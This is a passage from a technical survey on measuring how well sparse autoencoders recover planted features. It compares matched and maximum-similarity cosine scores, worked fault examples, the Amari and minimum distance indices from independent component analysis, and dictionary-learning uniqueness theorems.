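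A high average does not imply that every feature meets the condition, but the two scores stay close if only a few fall short. Suppose there are at least as many latents as features and all cosines are non-negative. The features that meet the condition can all keep their nearest latents, because no two of them share one. At worst, the rest add nothing to the matched score. If 5% of features fall short of 0.81, the gap between $R$ and $M$ is therefore at most $0.05 \times 0.81$, or about 0.04.

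This probably explains why nobody needed matching in the early planted-feature experiments. Conjecture used a score that is unaffected by surplus or repeated latents, and found almost complete recovery for dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true dictionary. Matching is also unaffected by these latents when every feature has its own good latent, so it would have given nearly the same scores.

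*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar argument for pairs of training runs. It assumes that both runs approach the same underlying features and that a positive margin separates those features. Small errors then cannot change the best assignment, so matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give the same result with probability tending to one.

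When a feature counts as recovered if its cosine with some latent is at least $\tau$, two features can share a latent only if their cosine with each other is at least $2\tau^2 - 1$. For a threshold of 0.9 this bound is 0.62, and few pairs of planted features are that close. Korznikov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, which lowers the bound to 0.28. Each of their 3,200 features, which are random directions in 100 dimensions, has about seven others within that range. One-to-one matching could therefore give a count below 43% for TopK, but it could not have raised the counts for the other three architectures.

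At a threshold of 0.7, two features can match the same latent if their cosine is at least −0.02, so a latent halfway between two perpendicular features would match both. Researchers often use this threshold to compare training runs, so the choice of rule could matter a great deal, but it made little difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used nearest neighbours because the search takes less compute and gives a result for each feature separately, then repeated the comparison with the Hungarian algorithm. Of the features that had a match under either rule, 97.8% had one under both.

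*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that the fraction of shared latents hardly changes when maximum similarity replaces one-to-one matching. The matched cosine similarities fall into a high group and a low group, so few latents lie in the range where preventing two latents from sharing a match would change how many count as shared.

### Constructed faults

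The scores can still disagree sharply on a bad dictionary. In the table below, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular true features, and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to both. All vectors have unit length, and the coefficients in the last row are rounded.

| Fault | Latents | $R$ | $C$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $f_1$, $f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplication | $f_1$, $f_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Merging | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, $u$ | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
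| Rotation by 45 degrees | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, $(f_2-f_1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Absorption | $f_1$, $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Splitting with a spare latent | $0.9f_1+0.436u$, $0.9f_1-0.436u$, $f_2$ | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.95 |

Matching reveals duplication that $C$ misses and merging that $R$ understates. Duplicates leave $C$ at 1 even though $f_2$ is missing. A merged latent is fairly close to both features, so $R$ counts it twice, and the second latent, which has learned nothing, does not affect $R$. $M$ counts each latent once, so it falls in both cases.

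The two scores can rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. The merged dictionary scores higher than the duplicated one on $R$ (0.707 against 0.5) but lower on $M$ (0.354 against 0.5). Which ranking is preferable depends on the purpose, since the duplicated dictionary has a single exact direction and the merged one has a single direction halfway between two features. But a reader can't tell from $R$ alone that one latent accounts for both of the moderate cosines.

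Reporting both maximum scores would catch each of these faults when it occurs alone, but the smaller of the two cannot replace the matched score when the faults occur together. For example, take four perpendicular features and the latents $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, $f_3$, $f_3$ and $f_4$. Here $R = 0.854$ and $C = 0.927$, but $M = 0.677$. The merged latent inflates $R$ and the duplicate inflates $C$, so neither score reflects both faults. A dictionary of fixed width could plausibly end up like this, since merging two features frees a latent, which may then learn a feature that another latent already represents.

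Merging is a likely fault in trained autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that minimising squared error tends to make an autoencoder with too few latents mix true features in a single latent. In that setting, however, the inequality is $M \le C$, and the matched score need not be lower than $R$.

Rotation leaves no gap between the scores. The two rotated latents span the same plane as the true features, and with codes of either sign they can reconstruct every point in it, but neither latent corresponds to a feature. All three scores fall to 0.707. They would fall to exactly the same value if each latent were 45 degrees off in some unrelated direction, $(f_1+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_2+u')/\sqrt2$ with $u'$ perpendicular to the rest. That dictionary has not even found the right plane. (The Amari index, which uses all the entries of a matrix rather than one per row or column, gives the rotated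 dictionary its worst possible value.)

Gerasimov and colleagues produced something close to this fault in training. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general position and 20 in a single plane. The 80 had near-perfect cosines with their matched latents and reappeared in almost every run. The 20 had lower cosines, and their matched latents had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In further tests, the learned subspaces resembled each other across runs more than expected by chance, but the individual directions did not.

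The separation condition is also very hard to meet in such a plane. Among twenty directions around a circle, some pair is at most 18 degrees apart, so a feature in the closest pair needs a latent within 9 degrees, a cosine of about 0.988. Nearest neighbours and matching are likely to disagree on features like these, and even a correct matching is weak evidence of whether the autoencoder has found the right subspace.

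Absorption involves a general feature and a more specific one that occurs along with it, such as "starts with the letter L" and "lion". The general latent stays off when the specific feature is present, and the specific latent contains both directions. In the table, $f_1$ is general and $f_2$ specific. The first latent points exactly along $f_1$, and the second is 45 degrees from $f_2$. Each feature has a different nearest latent, so the matched and maximum-similarity scores are the same. Their value of 0.854 is again what an unrelated 45-degree error in the second latent would give. The two cases differ in an entry outside the matching, the cosine between the second latent and $f_1$, which is 0.707 for absorption and 0 for an unrelated error.

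A softer form of matching can measure absorption directly. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) argue that separate pairwise similarities don't account for how latents share the available counterparts. They instead use optimal transport, which lets each latent divide its weight among several partners while keeping the total weight on each side fixed. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's total mean squared activation and compare latents by their activations.

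In an idealised model of absorption, the first autoencoder has separate general and specific latents, while in the second the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Suppose 30% of the weight of the first autoencoder's general latent comes from inputs where the specific feature is active. The best transport plan then sends 70% of that weight to the second autoencoder's general latent and 30%, the amount absorbed, to its specific latent. A one-to-one matching cannot represent this split because it gives each latent only one partner. The exact result holds only for these four latents in isolation, because in a full dictionary other latents can take some of the weight.

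### Splitting and spare latents

In the last row of the table, two latents lie on either side of $f_1$, each at a cosine of 0.9, and a third equals $f_2$. Matching assigns one of the two to $f_1$ and leaves the other out of the score, so $M$ and $R$ are both 0.95, the same as without the extra latent. If we remove the third latent instead, leaving two near $f_1$ and none near $f_2$, we get the duplication case again, with $R = M = 0.45$ and $C = 0.9$. Surplus latents therefore lower the matched score only when they leave another feature without a close latent.

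Duplicates can go undetected by all three scores in the same way. For example, the latents $f_1$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ have $R = C = M = 1$. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, several latents likewise share one decoder direction, but they are active on different inputs. Every score based on directions is then perfect, as long as the other features have latents too.

The split does show up in the activations. If a latent carries a share $q$ of the original latent's weight, the cosine between their activations over the data is $\sqrt{q}$, so each half of an even split scores 0.707. $M$ can still equal $R$, because matching the feature with one half does not lower the score when the other half can be left unmatched.

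In a less tidy case, they trained autoencoders with 64 latents from different seeds on the small language model TinyStories-1M, and compared two latents whose top words included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent evidently covers more than the first. A matching would record only a single cosine for the pair, which doesn't show this asymmetry.

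Spare latents also help explain a result from Song and colleagues. Their autoencoder with 160 latents for 80 planted features had a matched score of 0.95 against the true features, but two training runs matched each other at only 0.77. They attribute the difference to several latents matching one feature about equally well, so that different runs learn different sets. Matching against the true features uses only one latent per feature, while matching two runs uses all 160 latents from each.

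### Counting duplicates directly

A gap between $C$ and $M$ suggests duplication, but it also depends on how good the displaced latents' next-best partners are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define a more direct measure, feature uniqueness. For each latent $j$, let $i^*(j)$ be the true feature with the largest absolute cosine to it. Then

$$U = \frac{\left|\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, p \,\}\right|}{p} ,$$

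the number of different features that appear as someone's nearest, divided by the number of latents. Two copies of $f_1$ have a uniqueness of 0.5. The latents $f_1$, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which scored perfectly above, have a uniqueness of 2/3.

Uniqueness also limits how far matching can lower the score. Suppose there are at most as many latents as features. For every feature that is nearest to at least one latent, keep one such latent and set the others aside. The latents kept already have different partners, and those set aside make up a share $1-U$ of the dictionary. Each of them contributed at most 1 to the sum behind $C$, and a matching can give it some unused feature with a non-negative cosine. Hence

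$$C - (1-U) \;\le\; M \;\le\; C .$$

If uniqueness is 0.9, matching lowers the learned-to-true score by at most 0.1, and if uniqueness is 1, matching doesn't change it. In the four-feature example, uniqueness is 0.75 and the gap is 0.25, so the gap can equal the bound. Swapping features and latents gives a count of distinct nearest latents, which limits the gap between $R$ and $M$ and so measures merging.

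Uniqueness ignores how close each latent is to its nearest feature, so it does not measure recovery. A dictionary rotated by 44 degrees has a uniqueness of 1. Random latents also score well, particularly when there are many more features than latents. If their nearest features fell evenly across the true dictionary, $n$ random latents would score about 0.63 against $n$ features, and 4,096 random latents would score about 0.88 against 16,384 features. When there are more latents than features, even a dictionary that contains every true direction cannot exceed $n/p$, so a wide autoencoder can have low uniqueness simply because of its width.

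## The Amari index and the minimum distance index

The matched score and both maximum-similarity scores average one cosine per direction and don't use the rest of the similarity matrix, so none of them could distinguish absorption from an unrelated 45-degree error. Researchers in independent component analysis have long preferred scores that depend on every entry of a matrix, though they compute them from a different matrix.

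### Mixing and unmixing

Independent component analysis starts from $K$ sensors, each recording a different weighted sum of $K$ hidden signals, called the sources. The data are $x = As$, where $s$ holds the values of the sources at one moment and $A$ is an invertible mixing matrix whose columns are the true directions. The sources must be statistically independent but need not be sparse. Under these conditions, the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns, provided at most one source has a Gaussian distribution. Comon published this classical result in 1994, and *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (Jha, Besserve and Buchholz, 2026) restates it. Algorithms generally exploit the fact that a mixture of independent signals is closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. They commonly whiten the data first, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated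 with unit variance and leaves only a rotation to find. They then rotate the data until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

The result is an unmixing matrix $W$, whose outputs $y = Wx$ estimate the sources. Substituting the model for $x$ gives

$$y = WAs = Ps, \qquad P = WA .$$

(Here $P$ is this product, not a permutation.) The entry $p_{ij}$ is the weight of source $j$ in output $i$. If $W = A^{-1}$, then $P$ is the identity. Since order and scale are arbitrary, any scaled permutation (a matrix with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column) is just as good.

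The same scheme applies to a square, invertible learned dictionary $B$ if we set $W = B^{-1}$. Then $BP = A$, so column $j$ of $P$ contains the weights that combine the learned atoms into the true atom $a_j$.

### The Amari index term by term

In the mid-1990s Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, measured the success of their algorithm by

$$E(P) = \sum_i \alpha_i + \sum_j \beta_j , \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j |p_{ij}|}{\max_j |p_{ij}|} - 1, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i |p_{ij}|}{\max_i |p_{ij}|} - 1 .$$

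Each row term $\alpha_i$ belongs to one output. Dividing the row by its largest entry and subtracting 1 removes the dominant source, leaving the total weight of the other sources relative to it. For example, an output with weights 1, 0.1 and −0.05 contributes 0.15. Each column term $\beta_j$ belongs to one source and measures how far that source has spread across the outputs.

No term can be negative, because the largest entry is part of the sum. A term is zero only if its row or column has a single nonzero entry, so $E(P) = 0$ exactly when $P$ is a scaled permutation.

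The formula involves no matching. Several row maxima may lie in the same column, just as several features may share a nearest latent, but the two sums together still register such a collision. Take

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which both outputs carry source 1 and the second adds a trace of source 2. The rows contribute only 0.01 in total, but the first column contributes 1. In the transpose of this matrix, where one output mixes both sources equally, the large term comes from a row instead. These are the counterparts of duplicate and merged latents. Since it needs only maxima and sums, the index takes on the order of $K^2$ steps, against up to $K^3$ for an exact matching.

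### Normalisations

The largest possible value of $E$ is $2K(K-1)$, reached when all entries of $P$ have the same absolute value. Later papers divide the sum by different constants. *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices* (Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2012) divides by $K$, *Spectral Mixture Decomposition by Least Dependent Component Analysis* (Astakhov, Stögbauer and colleagues) divides by $2K$, and *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2006) divides by the maximum.

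Some papers still report the undivided sum. In *ℓ1-Regularized ICA*, Endo and Takeda (2024) report an average sum of 43.04 for FastICA, a widely used algorithm, on noisy synthetic data with ten sources. The table converts this average to the other scales.

| Divisor | Largest value, $K = 10$ | FastICA result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 43.04 |
| $K$ | 18 | 4.30 |
| $2K$ | 9 | 2.15 |
| $2K(K-1)$ | 1 | 0.24 |

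As a rule of thumb, Jha and colleagues treat a value under 0.1 as near-perfect, under 0.3 as good and 0.5 or more as a failure. Applying this rule without regard to the divisor would make the same FastICA result a clear failure on the third scale and a good separation on the fourth. A ten-by-ten matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has an undivided index of about 68, so 43 is closer to chance than to success.

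The index also still depends on the number of sources after division by $2K$. If every unwanted weight is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the dominant one, the index is $(K-1)\varepsilon$. An index of 0.1 therefore means that each unwanted weight is 10% of the dominant one with two sources, but about 0.3% with 30.

Another variant squares every absolute value, so a relative weight of 0.1 adds 0.01 instead of 0.1. Some authors call this version the Amari distance too. The squared and unsquared forms differ by more than a constant, so converting one into the other requires knowing $P$.

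### A rotated dictionary

Let the true atoms be two perpendicular unit vectors, and let the learned atoms be the same pair turned by an angle $\theta$ of at most 45 degrees. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest entry in every row and column is $\cos\theta$, so each of the four terms equals $\sin\theta/\cos\theta = \tan\theta$. Dividing their sum by $2K = 4$ gives an index of $\tan\theta$. The matched score is $\cos\theta$. For two sources, $2K$ and $2K(K-1)$ are equal, so the last two scales in the table agree.

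At 10 degrees the index is 0.176 and the matched score is 0.985. At 45 degrees the index is 1, its worst value, while the matched score is still 0.707. The index is most sensitive relative to the matched score when errors are small, because $\tan\theta$ then grows in proportion to the angle and $1 - \cos\theta$ only in proportion to its square. A one-degree error raises the index by 0.017 and lowers the matched score by 0.00015.

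For a single rotation, the two numbers carry the same information, since either one determines $\theta$, but people judge them by different standards. On the two-source scale, Jha and colleagues' threshold for failure corresponds to a rotation of 27 degrees, which has a matched score of 0.894, a score few people who train sparse autoencoders would call a failure.

### Absorption

In the absorption example, the true atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, and the learned ones are $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. Taking $f_1$ and $f_2$ as the coordinate axes,

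$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.707 \\ 0 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1.414 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column of $P$ gives the coefficients for building $f_2$ from the two latents. The coefficient on the second latent is 1.414, which adds one unit of $f_2$ and one unwanted unit of $f_1$. The coefficient on the first latent is −1, which cancels the unwanted unit. The first row contributes 1 to the sum and the second column contributes 0.707, while the other row and column contribute nothing. The index is therefore $1.707/4 = 0.427$.

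The matched score and the true-to-learned score are both 0.854 here. A pure rotation with that matched score would have an angle of 31 degrees and an index of 0.61. The index therefore ranks absorption above this rotation, although their matched scores are equal.

The −1 in the first row also indicates absorption in the activations. If $x = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2$, the first output is $s_1 - s_2$. Suppose the specific feature $f_2$ occurs only together with the general feature $f_1$ and at equal strength. Then, whenever $f_2$ occurs, the first output is zero and only the second latent is active. An autoencoder with non-negative activations can represent such data perfectly with one active latent at a time. It could not represent $f_2$ alone, because the first activation would have to be negative.

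### The objection about scale

Ilmonen and colleagues object that the Amari index changes when individual rows of $W$ are multiplied by constants, although the scale of each output is arbitrary. In the absorption example, multiplying the second row of $P$ by a constant leaves the row terms unchanged but changes the second column, so the index can take any value above 0.25 and up to 0.5, depending on the constant. The usual remedy is to give every source and every output unit variance. If the sources are uncorrelated, this happens to leave the index at 0.427 in the absorption example.

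The scale of the true sources also affects the index. In Amari and colleagues' demonstration, one source was noise between −1 and 1, and another was a square wave of height 0.01. An output that gives both sources a weight of 1 is almost pure noise, since the square wave adds at most 0.01. Its row still contributes at least 1 to the index, as it would if the two sources were the same size.

### The minimum distance index

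The minimum distance (MD) index, which Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2010), in *A New Performance Index for ICA*, proposed as an alternative, removes the dependence on the scale of the outputs. It is the distance from $P$ to the identity after the best reordering and rescaling of rows:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\; \inf_{Q}\; \lVert QP - I \rVert_F ,$$

where $Q$ ranges over all scaled permutations and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the root of the summed squares of the entries.

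Minimising over all these matrices looks hard, but the scales drop out. Suppose row $p_i$ of $P$ should represent source $j$. Its squared distance from the $j$th coordinate vector after multiplication by $c$ is $c^2\lVert p_i\rVert^2 - 2c\,p_{ij} + 1$. The best choice is $c = p_{ij}/\lVert p_i\rVert^2$, which leaves

$$1 - g_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}^2}{\sum_k p_{ik}^2} .$$

What remains is to give each row a different source so that the sum of the $g_{ij}$ is as large as possible. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves:

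$$\mathrm{MD} = \sqrt{\frac{K - \max_\pi \sum_i g_{i\pi(i)}}{K-1}} .$$

If the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, $g_{ij}$ is the squared correlation between output $i$ and source $j$. The MD index is then closely related to the activation-based matched score, except that the correlations are squared before averaging. Lietzén, Virta and colleagues (2020) use this connection to interpret the index in *Minimum Distance Index for BSS, Generalization, Interpretation and Asymptotics*. They divide by $\sqrt K$ instead of $\sqrt{K-1}$, which makes the squared index equal to 1 minus the mean squared correlation. With this scaling, an index of 0.1 corresponds to correlations of about 0.995 and an error variance of about a hundredth of the signal's variance.

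For the rotation, $g_{11} = g_{22} = \cos^2\theta$, so $\mathrm{MD} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos^2\theta} = \sqrt2\,\sin\theta$. This is 0.246 at 10 degrees and 1 at 45 degrees. For small angles, it grows in proportion to the angle, as the Amari index does. For absorption, the first row is split evenly between the two sources and the second contains only one source, so $\mathrm{MD} = \sqrt{2 - 1.5} = 0.707$, the same as for a 30-degree rotation. Rescaling the outputs does not change any of these values.

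The index never exceeds 1. Each row of the matrix of $g_{ij}$ sums to 1, so the average total over all possible assignments is 1, and the best total is at least that. In 2012, Ilmonen and colleagues described the worst case as one in which all rows of $P$ point in the same direction. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because at 45 degrees the two rows are perpendicular and the index is still 1. The index is 1 exactly when all rows have the same squared proportions, whatever their signs. A value of 1 can therefore mean either that the outputs are all copies of one mixture or that they are different mixtures of the same sources in equal parts.

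The MD index also has a theoretical advantage over the Amari index. For large samples, Ilmonen and colleagues can predict the MD index from the algorithm's statistical errors, and they argue that the Amari index allows no similar result, partly because its formula uses absolute values. In an example with three sources, they compare two runs of FastICA that differ only in the order they extract the sources. The theory gives typical MD values of about 0.050 and 0.040 at 10,000 samples, so changing the order alone lowers the error by about a fifth. *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (2018) cites the theory, the invariance and the ease of computation as reasons for choosing the MD index.

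The MD index only partly resolves the scale objection, because it ignores the scale of the estimates but not of the true sources. In the 10-degree rotation example, measuring the second source in units five times as large multiplies the second column of $P$ by 5. This raises the Amari index from 0.176 to 0.317 and the MD index from 0.246 to 0.662, although the outputs have not changed.

Ilmonen and colleagues found that minimising over both scales fails. Any triangular $P$ with a nonzero diagonal would have an index of zero, because suitable scales can make its off-diagonal entry arbitrarily small. The matrix for absorption is triangular, so absorption would get a perfect score. The index therefore needs a convention for the scale of the true sources, and planted features have two natural ones. Unit-length atoms give every feature the same weight, while unit-variance codes make leakage from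 a frequent or strong feature count for more than leakage from a rare or weak one.

Nordhausen warns in *MD*, the documentation of an R function for the index, that some packages write the mixing model in transposed form, so their users must transpose their matrices before computing $P$.

### Errors outside the span

Lietzén and colleagues point out that their version of the index also works when there are fewer sources than dimensions. $W$ can then be the pseudo-inverse of the learned dictionary, which gives the least-squares code for each data point. Both indices fail to detect one error in this setting.

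Suppose the learned atoms are $(f_1+u)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_2+u')/\sqrt2$, where $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular to each other and to both true atoms. The data have no component along $u$ or $u'$, so each output is $1/\sqrt2$ times the corresponding source. $P$ is therefore diagonal and both indices are zero, even though each learned atom is 45 degrees from the corresponding true atom.

| Learned pair | Matched score | Amari | Amari, squared | MD |
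|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.985 | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0.246 |
| Absorption | 0.854 | 0.427 | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated errors of 45 degrees | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same matched score but opposite extremes on the other three scores. The indices measure whether the outputs separate the sources, and the outputs do so when the errors are unrelated. But the reconstruction is poor because it contains only half of the original amount of each true atom, plus an equal amount of $u$ or $u'$. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct its input would therefore tend to remove the $u$ and $u'$ components, so rotation and absorption are more realistic faults.

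### Subspaces

Sometimes the sources come in groups that are independent of each other, but the sources within a group are dependent. The data then determine only the subspace that belongs to each group, and any invertible transformation within that subspace is equally valid. Szabó and Lőrincz adapt the Amari index by cutting $P$ into square blocks, one for each pair of groups, and replacing each block with the sum of its absolute entries. This gives an $M \times M$ matrix, where $M$ is the number of groups, and its index is zero exactly when each estimated group depends on a single true group. They tested their algorithm on 50 two-dimensional sources shaped like letters of the English and Greek alphabets, and the index averaged 0.0058 at 30,000 samples. *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (Szabó, 2010) extends the index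 to groups of unequal size.

For example, take four perpendicular features and rotate the first two by 45 degrees within their plane. The ordinary index, divided by $2K$, is 0.5. If the first two features form one group and the last two another, the block index is 0, because the learned atoms span the right planes. The block index could therefore help when planted features share a plane, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment. However, that experiment placed 20 features in the plane, which violates the block index's assumption that the mixing matrix is invertible.

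### The overcomplete obstacle

Sparse autoencoders rarely satisfy that assumption. Huben and colleagues set the number of latents to a chosen multiple of the activation dimension, and the dictionary has no inverse if that multiple is above 1.

No other choice of $W$ can solve the problem. Suppose there are $n$ true atoms in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$. Whatever $W$ is, the product $P = WA$ passes through an $m$-dimensional space, so its rank is at most $m$. A scaled permutation of size $n$ has rank $n$, so $P$ cannot be one, and neither index can reach zero even for a perfect dictionary.

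The three atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ in the plane show how far from zero they stay. If the learned dictionary is exactly right and $W$ is its pseudo-inverse,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & -0.24 & 0.30 \\ -0.24 & 0.68 & 0.40 \\ 0.30 & 0.40 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Amari index, divided by $2K$, is 1.00 out of a maximum of 2, and the MD index is 0.707. With this choice of $W$, a perfect dictionary has $g_{ii} = p_{ii}$ in each row, and the diagonal of $P$ sums to $m$. If the best assignment matches every row to its own source, the MD index is $\sqrt{(n-m)/(n-1)}$. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions this is 0.976, which is nearly the worst possible score even though the dictionary has no error.

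One could replace $P$ with the cosines between true and learned directions. At perfect recovery the diagonal entries are then 1, but the others are not zero, because the true features overlap. For random directions in $m$ dimensions the mean absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$, or 0.029 in 768 dimensions. Each row has 16,383 such entries, and their absolute values add up to about 472. The Amari index of a perfect dictionary, with the $2K$ divisor, is therefore also about 472. On the scale from 0 to 1 it is 0.029, which looks good only because the maximum is so large.

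This floor also makes real errors hard to see. If every latent has a cosine of only 0.7 with its own feature and otherwise points in a random direction, the index rises from 0.029 to 0.041, while the matched score falls from 1 to about 0.7. A completely random dictionary of the same size has an index of about 0.19. Squaring the entries improves the contrast, changing the three values to roughly 0.0013, 0.0027 and 0.06. But the floor still depends on the number of features, the dimension and how the features overlap, so values from different experiments are not comparable.

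A more promising substitute is the matrix of correlations between true and learned codes. If the planted features are uncorrelated and the autoencoder recovers every code, this matrix is a signed permutation, no matter how many features share the space, and both indices are zero apart from sampling noise. With thousands of features that noise is not negligible, because each row sums that many small chance correlations. If planted features occur together, the indices would again stay above zero even with perfect recovery. The result would also depend on the encoder, as the activation-based matched score does.

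No study of sparse autoencoders appears to report either index, though a use in an appendix could easily go unnoticed. Overcompleteness is a likely reason when studies compare directions, but it does not rule out applying the indices to codes, or to autoencoders with no more latents than dimensions.

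## Dictionary distances in sparse coding and compressed sensing

Theorems about dictionary learning often concern overcomplete dictionaries, for which the Amari and MD indices do not work. These theorems therefore compare atoms pair by pair, as the matched score does. They usually use distances instead of cosines, and many bound the error of every atom, which an average does not do.

### What a recovery theorem promises

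A uniqueness theorem gives conditions under which only one dictionary, up to order and scale, can explain the data. The condition on the dictionary comes from compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. There the researcher knows the matrix $A$ and wants the data point $Af$ to determine the code $f$. This works if $A$ satisfies the spark condition, which says that two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms never produce the same data point:

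$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } f, f' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

The difference between two such codes has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes the condition as $k < \operatorname{spark}(A)/2$.

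The three atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a spark of 3, so the condition holds for one active atom but fails for two. For example, the point $(3,4)$ is both a combination of the first two atoms and a multiple of the third. Sixteen random directions in eight dimensions have a spark of 9 with probability one, which allows up to four active atoms. The small planted experiment by Song and colleagues uses three active atoms.

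Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same condition is enough when the dictionary is unknown too. For $d$ atoms, they construct $N = k\binom{d}{k}^2$ sparse codes that can be used with any dictionary $A$ satisfying the spark condition. If another dictionary $B$ of $d$ atoms exactly reproduces all $N$ data points that $A$ generates from these codes, with at most $k$ active atoms each, then $A = BPD$ for some permutation matrix $P$ and invertible diagonal matrix $D$. Only $A$ has to satisfy the condition. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein required it of both dictionaries, as does the version that Song and colleagues use to argue that TopK autoencoders should agree between runs.

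For $k = 1$, the proof uses one data point along each true atom. $B$ must represent each point with a single atom, so every $a_i$ is a multiple of some $b_j$. If two true atoms were multiples of the same $b_j$, they would be multiples of each other, which would violate the spark condition. The true atoms therefore match one-to-one with atoms of $B$, and each matched pair has absolute cosine 1.

For larger $k$, the construction includes $k\binom{d}{k}$ data points for each set of $k$ true atoms. $B$ has only $\binom{d}{k}$ sets of $k$ atoms, so at least $k$ of these points use the same set from $B$. These $k$ points are linearly independent, so that set spans the same subspace as the $k$ true atoms. The rest of the proof intersects these subspaces. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$ meets the plane through $a_1$ and $a_3$ only in the line through $a_1$.

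This last step fails when many features share a plane, as 20 did in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment. Every pair of them spans the same plane, so intersecting the spans cannot isolate a single atom. Any three are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and the condition fails once two atoms can be active together. The theorem then gives no guarantee about individual atoms, which is consistent with the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues observed.

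The theorem identifies the atoms in the space where the data lie. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with natural image patches compressed to half their dimension by a random matrix. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked random, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches brought back the striped, edge-like atoms that sparse coding usually finds in images.

For 16 atoms with three active, the theorem requires $N$ = 940,800 data points. Hillar and Sommer show that fewer are enough if the codes are random. Four points for each of the 560 possible sets of three atoms, or 2,240 in total, then suffice with probability one. Song and colleagues' 50,000 points provide about 89 per set. But a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with 32 active has about $10^{80}$ possible sets, too many for any dataset to cover. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, and Hillar and Sommer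 leave noise to future work. They note that in experiments dictionary learning succeeds with less data than their bounds require.

Far fewer data points are enough when the codes are random and the dictionary is square. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that on the order of $n \log n$ data points determine an invertible dictionary of $n$ atoms up to permutation and scaling. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) fixes the length of every atom at 1, which leaves only permutations and signs, so a dictionary of $n$ atoms has $n!\,2^n$ equivalent versions, or eight for two atoms. It proves that on the order of $n \log n$ points make a square dictionary with sufficiently small overlaps between atoms a local minimum of the total absolute activation. This guarantee is weaker than uniqueness because it helps only an algorithm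 that starts close enough to the right answer.

In both theorems, two dictionaries are either equivalent or not, so neither theorem uses a distance. A distance is needed when the data are noisy or an algorithm stops before converging.

### From cosines to distances

For two unit-length atoms,

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b),$$

and if the sign of $b$ is free, the smaller of the two possible squared distances is $2 - 2|\cos(a,b)|$.

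| Absolute cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.447 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.775 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.414 |

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein also introduced K-SVD, a widely used dictionary-learning algorithm, in 2006. To test it, they drew 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 data points, each with three active atoms. They found the nearest learned atom to each true atom and counted the true atom as recovered if 1 minus the absolute cosine was under 0.01, which requires an absolute cosine above 0.99. The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 mentioned earlier, from studies of sparse autoencoders, are more lenient and allow Euclidean distances about 3 and 4.5 times as large.

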